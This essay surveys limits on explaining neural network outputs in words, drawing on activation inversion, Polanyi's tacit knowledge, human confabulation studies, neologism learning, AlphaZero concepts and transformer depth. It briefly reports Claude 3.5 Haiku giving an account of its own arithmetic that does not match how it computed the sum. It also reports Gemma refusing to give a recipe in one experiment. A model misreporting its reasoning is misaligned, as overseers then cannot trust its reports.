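The results so far depend on how error is measured. In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) decoded texts from single activations and scored the results in several ways. For one Llama model, word overlap between the original and decoded texts fell from 0.46 at 16 tokens to 0.30 at 256, on a scale from 0 to 1. A score for whether the decoded text kept the topic never fell below 0.68. When they paired activations with unrelated texts during training, performance collapsed, so the decoder was not just guessing plausible sentences.

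One example was a list of submissions to the 37th Academy Awards for Best Foreign Language Film, which mentioned 18 films. The decoder produced a list for the 80th Academy Awards with 14 films. This output would be almost perfect for finding out what the text was about but useless for finding out the year.

Squared distance can overrate or underrate how well a description captures causal reasons. Suppose, to simplify, that one of the 4,096 equal-variance numbers determines whether the model treats Dallas as being in Texas or in California. That number accounts for 0.02% of the variance. A description could get every other number exactly right, score 99.98%, and still lead its reader to expect "Sacramento". The word "Texas" alone would preserve almost none of the variance, but a reader could use it to predict "Austin" and to predict what would happen if someone replaced Texas with another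 state.

A more suitable error measure would count wrong predictions about interventions, and the narrow-channel argument looks much weaker on that measure. The answer to a yes-or-no question like "would the output change if we removed this?" carries at most 1 bit, however large the activation is. A 1,550-bit page can therefore hold 1,550 such answers, even if they are all unrelated.

The number of possible interventions grows quickly with the number of features. Twenty features that an experimenter can switch on or off allow about a million combinations, and if the results followed no pattern, reporting them would take about a million bits. If they do follow a pattern, a sentence may be enough. Which case applies to a given output depends on how regular the network is, and researchers have to find this out by experiment because they can't infer it from capacity alone. None of the inversion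 studies used interventions to score their reconstructions.

Measuring the information in explanations doesn't avoid the problem. *Measuring Information in Text Explanations* (Zhu and Rudzicz, 2023) treats an explanation E as the output of two channels, one from the model's input X and one from its answer Y. It calls the mutual information I(X; E) the explanation's relevance and I(Y; E) its informativeness. The paper estimates both on a task of classifying whether one sentence supports, contradicts or is neutral towards another. It finds a slight trade-off between relevance and informativeness for free-text explanations, but not for highlighted words from the input.

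With three possible answers, Y has at most 1.58 bits of entropy, so an "explanation" that merely repeated the answer would be maximally informative. ChatGPT wrote the free-text explanations after receiving the correct label and the word "because", so they could be informative about the label without describing how any model had arrived at it. Mutual information is also symmetric and does not account for interventions. A barometer reading has high mutual information with a coming storm but does not cause it.

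### Explaining a whole model

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, studies limits on explaining a model's behaviour across all inputs. Rao treats the model as a function f and an explanation as another function g that approximates it, and measures each function's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity K, the length of the shortest program that computes it. A perfect explanation has to be as complex as the model, so any explanation with K(g) clearly below K(f) must give a different output from the model for at least one input. If g agreed with f on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could not be greater than K(g).

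The theorem is correct, but it allows for an explanation that is wrong about only a single prompt, which could be one that nobody will ever type. K(f) can also be far smaller than the list of weights. For example, a one-line program gives the same answers as the addition network, apart from any mistakes the network makes.

That program also shows that Rao's definition differs from the one needed here. The clock and pizza networks compute nearly the same sums, so in Rao's sense one short program could explain both. But a reader couldn't tell from it which method either network uses.

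Rao also examines smooth functions, whose output can't change by more than L for each unit of change in the input. One can approximate such a function by dividing the input space into a grid and storing one value per cell. For an error of at most δ, the number of cells grows like (L/δ)^d, where d is the number of input dimensions. With ten dimensions, halving the error takes 1,024 times as many cells. A method that works for every smooth function needs storage that grows this fast, but a function with a simple pattern can need much less. Near a single input, one stored value is enough if the output varies by less than δ in that neighbourhood.

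Rao concludes that regulators can't have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error all at once. This is a fair warning against demanding a short text that predicts a large model's output for every input. But the judge is asking about one defendant, so a local explanation with a stated range may be enough. A constant value would be a poor explanation, though, because it doesn't show what would have changed the prediction.

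### Learning the reasons by asking

Someone has to discover the reasons before writing them down, and this step can also be a bottleneck. Popular methods such as LIME and KernelSHAP use only the model's inputs and outputs. They hide random parts of the input, record how the output changes, and estimate from many queries which parts matter.

Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, analyse this procedure as communication over a noisy channel. The message is the set of k features that matter, out of d in total. If all such sets are equally likely, identifying the right one takes log₂ of the number of possible sets. For two features out of twelve there are 66 sets, so this is about 6 bits. Each query delivers a limited amount of information. In the simplest case, where the features' effects add up and the noise is Gaussian, the amount for a given mask is:

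½ log₂(1 + variance of the signal / variance of the noise)

If the message requires more bits per query than the channel's capacity, the probability of a wrong answer approaches 1 as the problem grows, whatever method the investigator uses. If it requires fewer, the best possible method succeeds. In simulations, regressions that imitate LIME and KernelSHAP needed more queries than the best possible method.

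Another test used a photograph of an astronaut and a simple function that only added up the brightness of the face. With 800 queries, the resulting map failed to locate the face when the image was split into about 10,000 separate pixels, but succeeded with about 60 larger patches. Selecting an arbitrary 800 pixels out of 10,000 takes about 4,000 bits, while selecting 5 patches out of 60 takes about 22.

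This limit applies to what an investigator can learn from outside the network by hiding parts of the input. It doesn't apply in this form to researchers who can read and change the activations directly. It also isn't a limit on language. Once an investigator has worked out which two of the twelve features matter, identifying them takes only about 6 bits, which fit in a short sentence.

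## The view that some knowledge cannot be put into words

Many skilled people can't explain how they do what they do, however long they have. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi built a theory of knowledge on this. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), he points out that people can cycle or swim without being able to say how they keep their balance or stay afloat, and may even be entirely wrong about how they do it. Similarly, people can recognise a friend's face at a glance, though any description of the friend will usually fit millions of others. Polanyi later summarised the idea in a well-known phrase, "we can know more than we can tell". The essay *Tacit knowledge* (2020) notes that the exact meaning of this is hard to state, because what counts as tacit depends on what counts as telling.

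Polanyi explains the gap by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. People have *focal* awareness of what they attend to, and *subsidiary* awareness of what they rely on while attending to it. A blind man feeling his way with a stick attends to the objects at its tip and relies on the jerks of the handle against his palm. Polanyi thinks nobody can be aware of the same thing in both ways at once. A pianist who concentrates on his fingers may be unable to play, and a word loses its meaning if someone repeats it twenty times while listening to the sound. On this view, people can't report the details of a skill while using it because reporting them requires attention that disrupts the skill.

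### What the knower can't say and what nobody can say

Polanyi accepts that scientists can sometimes describe what the skilled person can't. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966), he gives a rule for staying upright on a bicycle. A cyclist who is tipping over at an angle a, at speed v, has to steer into a curve of radius r, where:

r ∝ v²/a

To correct the same angle of imbalance at twice the speed, a cyclist must steer a curve with four times the radius. Few cyclists could state this rule and nobody learns to ride from it, but Polanyi stated it in one sentence.

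An experiment by Hefferline and colleagues, which Polanyi also discusses, shows even more clearly that other people can sometimes describe what the knower cannot. People learned to silence an unpleasant noise by twitching a muscle so slightly that they couldn't feel it. Only the experimenters, who had amplified the muscle's electrical signals a million times, could report the twitches.

These examples show that a person with a skill may be unable to describe it. To argue that nobody can describe it, Polanyi relies on a strict standard for telling. A teacher's instructions always leave a gap that pupils have to close themselves, and he counts whatever they discover in closing it as something the teacher couldn't tell them. By this standard, a text conveys a skill only if readers can acquire the skill just by reading it. An explanation of a network's output doesn't have to meet that standard.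 The judge wants to know why the model predicted that the defendant would reoffend, and doesn't need to learn how to make such predictions.

The sociologist Harry Collins sorts tacit knowledge by what keeps it from being explicit. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he calls it *relational* when people could state it but don't, perhaps because they are keeping a secret or don't realise the other person needs it. In the 1970s, Collins studied physicists trying to copy a new kind of laser, and found nobody who had succeeded using published papers alone. One reason was that a certain wire had to be short. Some physicists had copied a working layout, short wire included, without knowing that the wire's length mattered, although this was easy to state once someone knew it.

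*Somatic* tacit knowledge depends on the human body and brain. Collins's example is balancing on a bicycle, which he argues people with much faster brains could do by following Polanyi's formula. *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a community. Cycling in traffic, for example, requires a sense of what drivers expect from cyclists, which differs between countries and changes over time. Collins thinks people can acquire this knowledge only by taking part in the community's life, and that nobody knows how to write it down. It is the only one of his three kinds that he thinks science can't yet describe.

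### Knowing how and knowing that

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle objected to the idea that an action is intelligent only if the person has first considered the rules for it. In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946), he imagines a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule and maxim that comes to mind. The opponent memorizes them all but still plays badly, because they don't see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. Another maxim about when to use the others would raise the same difficulty. People can also consider a rule well or badly, so if every intelligent act needed an earlier intelligent act of considering a rule, nobody could ever start.

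Ryle finds the same regress in a puzzle by Lewis Carroll. A pupil understands an argument's premises and its conclusion, but doesn't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds the premise that if the others are true, so is the conclusion. The pupil accepts this too and still doesn't see it. Reasoning requires the ability to draw a conclusion from premises, and accepting another premise doesn't provide that ability.

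The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* reports that philosophers disagree about exactly how the regress argument works. At most, the argument shows that having a stock of true sentences is different from being able to use them. It doesn't show that skills can't be described, and Ryle himself holds that it is always possible in principle to explain why a skilled person tends to succeed.

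In *Knowing How* (2001), Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied that knowing how to do something is knowing a fact. People often use facts without considering them first. For example, someone who turns a doorknob knows that this will open the door but doesn't have to think it, so the regress never begins. In the simplified version of their account in *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if she knows that such-and-such is a way for her to ride one, and knows it "under a practical mode of presentation". This last condition is meant to exclude people who have only read books about cycling. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that it doesn't solve the problem, and Navarro (2021), in *Knowing how to*, describes the proposal as highly contested. Even if Stanley and Williamson are right, Hannah may not be able to put the fact she knows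 into words. She knows that *this* is a way to ride, and "this" points to a movement without describing it.

Some of the states behind people's judgements may not be knowledge in the ordinary sense. In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978), Stephen Stich uses the term *subdoxastic* for states that help to produce beliefs without being beliefs, such as the rules of grammar that speakers apply without knowing them. Speakers aren't conscious of these states and can't reason from them freely. Suppose a linguist holds the theory that no grammatical rule has a certain property, but the linguist's own brain uses a rule that does. Having that rule doesn't help the linguist to see that the theory is wrong. But a colleague could work out the rule from the linguist's judgements about sentences and write it down, and the linguist could then use it as evidence.

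### Sexing day-old chicks

Hatcheries need to separate male chicks from females within hours, and specialists do this by looking at a bump the size of a pinhead for about half a second. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that these specialists claim that in many cases they have no idea how they decide. Their skill looks like the kind of knowledge Polanyi meant when he wrote that training in recognising rocks, plants and diseases "cannot be put into words, nor even conveyed by pictures".

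In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) tried to put into words how experts tell male chicks from females. They watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, and asked him to circle the important area on a set of photographs. Comparing the circled areas, they noticed that the bump there was usually convex in males and flat or concave in females. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch. Some of the other experts already called males "round" and females "pointy", but none remembered seeing a similar diagram during training.

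The researchers then showed 18 photographs, half of them of males, to 36 students and academics with no experience of the task. After sorting the photographs once, about half the novices spent a minute with an instruction sheet that described where to look and what shapes to look for. They then sorted the photographs again in a different order, and their average score rose from 60.5% to 84%. The average for novices without the sheet fell from 59.0% to 54.1%. Five professionals, who had done the job full-time for 24 years on average, scored 72% on the same photographs.

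The novices hadn't become better chick sexers than the professionals. The photographs came from a 1941 article on rare and difficult types, and the professionals normally handled live chicks, whose shape they could check by pressing. At work, they reported over 99% accuracy on about 960 chicks an hour. They said it took two or three months to reach 95% and several more years to learn the rare types. The sheet didn't cover the rare types or how to hold a chick. It also included sketches, so the result doesn't show that words alone would have been enough.

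The mistakes are more informative about causal reasons than the scores are. Across the photographs, novices' mistakes were only weakly correlated with professionals' mistakes before instruction (0.21), but strongly correlated afterwards (0.82). This suggests that the professionals had also been relying on the shape of the bump. In one photograph of a female, the angle accidentally made a concave bump look convex, and all five professionals classified the chick as male. That is close to an intervention, since the apparent shape changed and the chick's sex didn't. A proper test would alter the bump in many photographs and change nothing else.

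### How well people report their own reasons

Chick sexers admit that they don't know how they decide. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people who don't know often give confident reasons anyway. In one study, 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the rightmost pair nearly four times as often as the leftmost. None mentioned position as a reason, and almost all denied its influence when asked directly. In other studies, people who hadn't taken part guessed much the same reasons as the participants gave. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices by relying on general ideas about what causes such choices.

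Smith and Miller replied in 1978 that these studies compared individuals' reports with effects measured across groups, an objection Šekrst and Geld summarise. In the stocking study, for example, about a quarter of the shoppers would have chosen the rightmost pair even if position had made no difference. Some of those who denied its influence were therefore probably right, but the data can't show which ones.

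Choice blindness experiments get around this by recording each person's choice. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographed faces and asked which they found more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked participants why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the switch immediately in only 13% of these trials, or in about a quarter counting later suspicions. In the rest, many defended a choice they hadn't made. One said he liked earrings, although only the woman he had rejected was wearing them. This is confabulation, a fluent but false statement about a cause, made without intent to deceive. Šekrst and Geld report that the researchers found few systematic differences in language between explanations of real and switched choices.

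People still know something about their choices. In a 2021 study by Rebouillat and colleagues, which Šekrst and Geld also describe, misleading feedback influenced people's reports more when their internal evidence for the decision was weak. The reports seem to combine real traces of the decision with what the person learns afterwards.

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people who think aloud during a task can report what they are attending to, such as the digits they are carrying in a sum. They go wrong when asked *why* they did something, because they then have to infer a cause. Fox and colleagues' meta-analysis of 94 studies, cited by Šekrst and Geld, found that plain thinking aloud had no detectable average effect on accuracy, but that having to describe or explain their thinking changed people's performance.

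Putting something into words can also interfere with knowing it. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990) showed people a video of a bank robbery. Some then spent five minutes describing the robber's face, and 38% of them later picked him out of a set of photographs, compared with 64% of those who had done an unrelated task. They called this verbal overshadowing. Alogna and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment in 22 laboratories with the original timing, in which people described the face just before seeing the photographs, and found that describing it lowered correct identifications by 16 percentage points. In 31 laboratories where people described the face straight after the video and then waited, the drop was only 4 points. The effect is therefore real, but it is smaller than first reported and depends on timing. Part of the drop may come from people becoming more reluctant to choose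 anyone, because the robber's photograph was always in the set and choosing no one was always a mistake.

### Information lost on the way to a word

*Sources of Richness and Ineffability for Phenomenally Conscious States* (Ji, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2023) offers a mathematical account of why experiences seem too rich for words. It describes the state of a brain as a long list of numbers, one for each neuron's activity. As these numbers change, the state traces a path, and many paths settle into the same stable pattern, called an attractor. For example, someone looking at a line drawing of a cube sees it facing one way or the other, never a mixture.

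In this model, working memory passes on only the attractor A, and a word is a label for it. The path X determines which attractor it ends in, but the attractor doesn't determine the path, so:

H(X) = H(A) + H(X | A)

The last term is the information lost, and Ji and colleagues measure ineffability by this kind of loss. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely paths, and 128 of them lead to each of eight attractors. The path then carries 10 bits and the attractor carries 3. If the language has four words, each covering two attractors, a word carries 2 bits, and the other 8 bits about the path are lost.

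How much this matters depends on who is listening. Let s be Alice's experience and m her message to Bob. Like Rao, Ji and colleagues use Kolmogorov complexity. They measure what Bob is missing by the shortest program that could reconstruct s from m and a description of how his own brain behaves. On average:

K(s | m, Bob) ≤ H(S | m) + K(Alice | Bob) + a constant

K(Alice | Bob) is the length of the shortest program that turns a description of Bob's brain into one of Alice's. If their brains are alike, a short message can convey a lot. If Bob has been blind from birth and Alice is describing red, the upper limit on how much is lost is much higher. Because it gives only an upper limit, the formula allows for a large loss between dissimilar people but doesn't prove that one occurs.

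Ji and colleagues apply this to Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows every fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Many people think she learns something new when she first sees red. Ji and colleagues suggest that she gains an ability. Memorising how brains respond to red doesn't make her own brain respond that way. They also hold that experiences are "describable in principle", even to a listener with no background, because a finite program could specify them.

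This is a model, not an experiment, and it counts every difference between two brain states as richness, even those that never affect what a person does. Omitting such differences may not make an explanation any worse, just as omitting the last decimal places of an activation may not.

### What carries over to a network

The evidence that people misreport their reasons applies most directly to models, and it is a reason to be cautious when asking a model for its reasons. Claude 3.5 Haiku's schoolbook account of how it added 36 and 59 is the kind of answer Nisbett and Wilson would have predicted. Some internal states of models also closely resemble Stich's subdoxastic states, because they affect a model's output but the model can't report them or use them in other reasoning.

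Other human limits don't apply to neural networks, because researchers can record every activation. In the model by Ji and colleagues, a listener receives only the word. A language model also discards information when it picks a token, since many different activations lead to the same one, but a researcher can copy the activation first. Copying it doesn't disturb the computation the way a pianist's attention disturbs the music. Researchers can also answer Smith and Miller's objection. They can't send a shopper back to the same moment with the stockings in a different order, but they can rerun a model from the same state with its input reordered.

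Polanyi also observed that a clue looks different when someone isolates it from the whole. Similarly, the effect of one feature in a network can depend on many others, so correct descriptions of single parts may still fail to explain the output. This makes the output harder to explain, but researchers can change several features together and describe what happens.

Ryle's regress doesn't arise inside the network, because a chip can multiply without a sentence explaining how. The regress does apply to the person reading the explanation, who has to know how to use it. In that sense Polanyi is right that "a wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable", but the same is true of recipes and bus timetables, which people can still use.

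Of Collins's categories, somatic knowledge matters least here, because a network that only processes text has no body to balance and its hardware follows a known design. Relational knowledge matters in practice, since a company can keep a model's weights and training data secret. Collective knowledge raises the hardest problem. Suppose a model flags a message as rude. Researchers could identify the activation responsible without knowing anything about manners. But if they explain the verdict by saying "the model treated the message as rude", they need readers who can recognise rudeness in new cases. If Collins is right, no list of rules could replace that ability. The explanation can be short and faithful because readers have already learned from their community what counts as rude. They would have no such background for the distinctions Pierucci and colleagues have in mind, which match no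 human concept.

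## The view that new words or other notations are needed

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people who study AI should invent new words for it, much as chess players have "fork" and "pin" to discuss a position briefly. Their premise is that humans and machines divide the world into different concepts. Some machine concepts have no human counterpart, and the authors expect those that seem to have one to differ from it on closer inspection. For example, researchers at OpenAI found a unit whose activation roughly followed whether a text was positive or negative, and named it the "sentiment neuron". The familiar word makes it easy to assume that the unit tracks what people mean by sentiment. A new label would remind researchers that they still have to find out what the unit tracks.

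Hewitt and colleagues grant that people may be able to describe any concept in existing words if the description is long enough, but think the result would often be too cumbersome to use. Without the word "house", people would have to describe one each time, and they couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse". So Hewitt and colleagues disagree with the optimists less than their paper's title suggests. A new word makes an explanation shorter for readers who have learned it, but someone has to teach them its meaning first.

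### Teaching a model a new word

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tried this on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google. They added one token to its vocabulary and initially gave it the embedding (the list of numbers that represents a token) of an unrelated word. They put the new token into requests of the form "Give me a ___ answer" and paired each request with two replies, one with the intended quality, such as being one sentence long, and one typical of the model. Training adjusted only the new embedding, to make the first kind of reply more likely, so the model behaves exactly as before when a prompt doesn't contain the new word.

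The researchers did this for seven qualities, including length, flattery and wrongness. On average, the new word closed 92% of the gap between the model's usual replies and the training examples. They also asked the model what the word meant, although nobody had told it. Gemma described the word for wrong answers as meaning "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".

Gemma might have made this up, so the researchers replaced the new word with Gemma's own definition and measured the effect. Long definitions, which a stronger model condensed from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire, closed 83% of the gap on average. Among single-word synonyms, the one Gemma gave most often closed 25%, and the best one closed 39%.

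Some of these synonyms, which the researchers call machine-only synonyms, work on models but puzzle people. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced one-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median reply of Gemini-2.5-Flash, a different model that had never received the new token, from 37 sentences to 4. Conversely, "lengthy" seems a perfect definition of the word for long answers, but it closed only 13% of the gap.

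Other odd synonyms may come from the embedding a new word starts with. The word that made Gemma overuse "like" started with the embedding of "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". None of them closed more than 5% of the gap. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) reports that a model asked about a new word sometimes made up other new words in reply.

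Replacing the word with its definition tests whether the definition produces the behaviour, which is weaker than testing whether it is accurate. The long definition of the word for wrong answers closed 127% of the gap, meaning the replies it produced scored as more wrong than the training examples. But that definition was an instruction to answer with a random word or a string of characters, which differs from giving an incorrect answer.

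People also already had words for the seven qualities. A further experiment came closer to a machine concept. The researchers trained a word for replies to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability than to a reference reply. Gemma produced such replies 67% of the time when given the new word, and 28% when given five examples instead. Anyone can use this word in a request without knowing what makes Gemini assign a reply a higher probability.

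### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Even so, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong matches between its activations and chess concepts that people already have names for. The match may be weaker deeper inside a network. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. They found that its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, while its deeper layers encoded them with only 50–65% accuracy. The deeper layers may use other concepts, or they may hold the same ones in a form that is harder to detect.

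Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts that people don't have. AlphaZero chooses a move by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The researchers compared the network's activations along the continuation it preferred (z⁺) with those along worse ones (z⁻). They treated a concept as a direction v in the activations, and looked for the v with the smallest total size that satisfied this condition at every step t:

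v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t)

The product on each side measures how strongly the concept is present, so the condition requires the concept to be at least as strong in the preferred line as in the other. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.

Most directions found this way were useless or already familiar, so the researchers applied two filters. They first checked whether they could teach each direction's concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating it. This removed 97.6% of the directions. They then kept only directions that they could reconstruct more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest and left fewer than 2 in 100 of the original set.

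Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
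| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the four grandmasters' scores rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. All four studied concept puzzles, so they could not be compared with players who had studied other AlphaZero moves. The grandmasters may simply have learned to look for more counterintuitive moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but think it is less likely with players at this level because they look for such moves anyway.

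The grandmasters never received a name or description for any concept. If they did learn the concepts, they learned them from examples, as people learn many tacit skills. The researchers deliberately avoided having to find words for the concepts, so this doesn't show that words would have failed.

They explain one of the puzzles quite well in words. The grandmaster puts a bishop on the natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. The pawn's advance exposes Black's king, so White can later sacrifice the queen and come out ahead. Without the pawn on h6, the sacrifice would lose. This explanation includes what would have happened otherwise, and it uses only ordinary chess terms.

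They found it hard to describe the concept that this puzzle shares with others. They suggest that it uses tactics to exploit the opponent's weaknesses, in order to achieve strategic and preventive goals, but that description would fit a lot of good chess. Even so, the grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

The explanation of the bishop move is also more about chess than about AlphaZero. It explains why the move is good, which may not be what caused the network to choose it. The search for v finds directions that accompany AlphaZero's preferred lines, and the filters test whether those directions are teachable and new. None of these steps changes v inside AlphaZero to see whether the network then picks another move, so v could, like the barometer, be a sign of the choice rather than its cause.

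### English or code

Some researchers think English is too imprecise for explaining neural networks and would rather use a formal language. Their evidence comes from a 2023 OpenAI project in which Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 describe the neurons in GPT-2. GPT-4 then used each description alone to predict the neuron's activation at each token of other passages. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation.

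Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked 300 of the roughly 1,700 descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. They wrote sentences containing words that each description covered, and searched a large body of text for other words that activated the described neuron. The neurons activated on only 64% of what their descriptions covered, and the descriptions covered only 50% of what activated the neurons. For example, a neuron described as responding to days of the week did not respond to "Thursday" in one sentence, but responded in a sentence about Philadelphia.

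A bad description could get a high score because the original test used only ten passages, five that strongly activated the neuron and five random ones. Suppose a neuron responds to "2000" and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". Five random passages will almost never mention 2001, so the test will miss the mistake.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions identified causes. To illustrate the test, they use the prompt "The year after 2023 is". If a neuron carries the year, giving it the value it has for the year 2000 should make the model answer 2001. They ran such swaps on groups of neurons, in tasks such as converting units and naming capitals. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions had no more effect than randomly chosen ones. Neurons chosen because they activated on the relevant words had a much larger effect. No single neuron changed the model's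 behaviour in any task they tried, so part of the problem may be that one neuron is too small a unit to explain.

Huang and colleagues then argue that English is a poor medium for such descriptions. One description reads "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether question marks count. More than 30% of the descriptions contain the phrase "related to". People could agree on a stricter form of English, but readers would need training to understand it. They think an existing programming language might work better.

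Programs have the advantage of precision, because anyone can run one on a new input and see what it predicts. But vagueness doesn't explain the error rates that Huang and colleagues found, since they had removed ambiguous sentences from the test. A program listing the seven days of the week would have made the same mistake about "Thursday". Some descriptions are also hard to turn into code. Huang and colleagues used a short program to check descriptions about spelling, but relied on another language model, GPT-3.5, to decide whether words matched descriptions about meaning. Nobody has a short program for "related to Shanghai", and one for "rude" would be even harder to write.

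### Scores for descriptions today

Researchers still use scores like these, now often for features found in a model's activations by sparse autoencoders, another kind of helper network. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found that the scores depend more on how researchers run the test than on the type of autoencoder. For scores based on predicted activations in one small model, the random choice of example passages accounted for 59% of the variation, and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%. Average scores stayed fairly stable, but on three of the four measures, the ten best features from two random draws overlapped about as much as expected by chance, or less.

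A language model can even pass some tests of a description without reading it. In fuzzing, the model reads a description and a passage with some words marked, and judges whether the marked words fit the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that passages where the feature was inactive usually had more marks in a public collection of these tests. A rule that only counted the marks was right 96.9% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of passage, compared with 83.8% for the language models. That rule required the number of marks in the inactive passages, but a version without this information still reached 90.2% on new features, compared with 84.4% for the models.

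Chen also re-examined 400 of the neurons from the 2023 project. A rule based only on the order of the passages in the file achieved a correlation of 0.23, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4's predictions from the descriptions. Descriptions can still be informative. After Chen removed such clues from passages for 49 GPT-2 features, one model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the true activations when it received the right descriptions, and 0.01 when the descriptions were shuffled. A high score is therefore informative only when compared with the score that a rule can get without the description.

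### When a name explains something

The main objection to new words is that people can name a state without understanding it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim concede this, and say that new words only let people refer to a concept briefly. They recommend starting with concepts just beyond what people already understand, as Schut and colleagues did when they taught such concepts to world chess champions.

One of their own experiments shows how a new word can acquire some meaning. They trained the word on replies that a Gemma model had rated highly. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" good in this new sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one. When they asked for one that was "extremely not" good, it refused to give a recipe, although the training hadn't included any negations. Gemma gave the first kind of reply an average rating of 3.8 out of 5 and the second 3.2. People can learn from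 this that Gemma tends to rate refusals low, and they can say so in existing words.

A name such as "state K" would help the judge only if it came with facts about the state, for example that previous convictions activate it, that a change of address doesn't, and that the prediction reverses when researchers suppress it. "K" is then a convenient abbreviation, but the explanation is in the ordinary sentences about it.

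Neologism training doesn't supply those sentences for a prediction the model has already made. It creates a new input that produces a chosen behaviour, but the judge needs someone to find the state that was active when the model read the file.

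## Whether transformers reason in steps that words cannot follow

When Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the Dallas prompt, it got from Dallas to Texas without writing "Texas". Researchers could still describe this latent step in a sentence. Longer latent reasoning might be harder to describe, especially if it doesn't divide into steps like "Dallas is in Texas". How long latent reasoning can get depends on the model's layers.

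### How far a model gets without writing

Each layer of a transformer, including its attention, can use only what the layers below it have computed. A model with 48 layers therefore has 48 rounds of computation before it picks a token, however long the prompt is. It can do a vast number of calculations in parallel within a round, but a chain of calculations in which each needs the previous result has to fit into the 48 rounds.

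Suppose a prompt lists a series of shuffles of five cups and asks where each cup ends up. Doing the shuffles in order takes as many rounds as there are shuffles. A network can use fewer rounds by merging neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, and so on. This takes six rounds for 64 shuffles and ten for 1,024. The number of rounds still grows with the list, so a network with a fixed number of layers will eventually have too few, unless there is a cleverer method, and complexity theorists generally believe there isn't one.

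The class TC⁰ describes what a fixed number of rounds can achieve. It contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve using gates for "and", "or", "not" and majority vote. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results put transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved a tighter limit for models that store each number in a constant number of bits. Those models fall within AC⁰, a smaller class defined without majority gates, which excludes the problem of checking whether a long string contains an odd number of ones.

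Writing lifts the limit because each token the model writes goes back into its first layer, carrying as much of the top layer's result as fits into a token. In the cup problem, the model can write down the arrangement after each shuffle, so each step has to deal with only one shuffle. Li and colleagues proved that with T written steps, a transformer of fixed depth can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve.

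How much a transformer gains from writing out intermediate steps depends on how the number of steps grows with the length of the input. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, found that a logarithmic number of steps adds little, while a linear number makes transformers meaningfully more capable of sequential computation. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises their result as showing that, with a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. With no limit on the number of steps, they can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. In the proofs, the written tokens record the machine's state and the contents of its tape.

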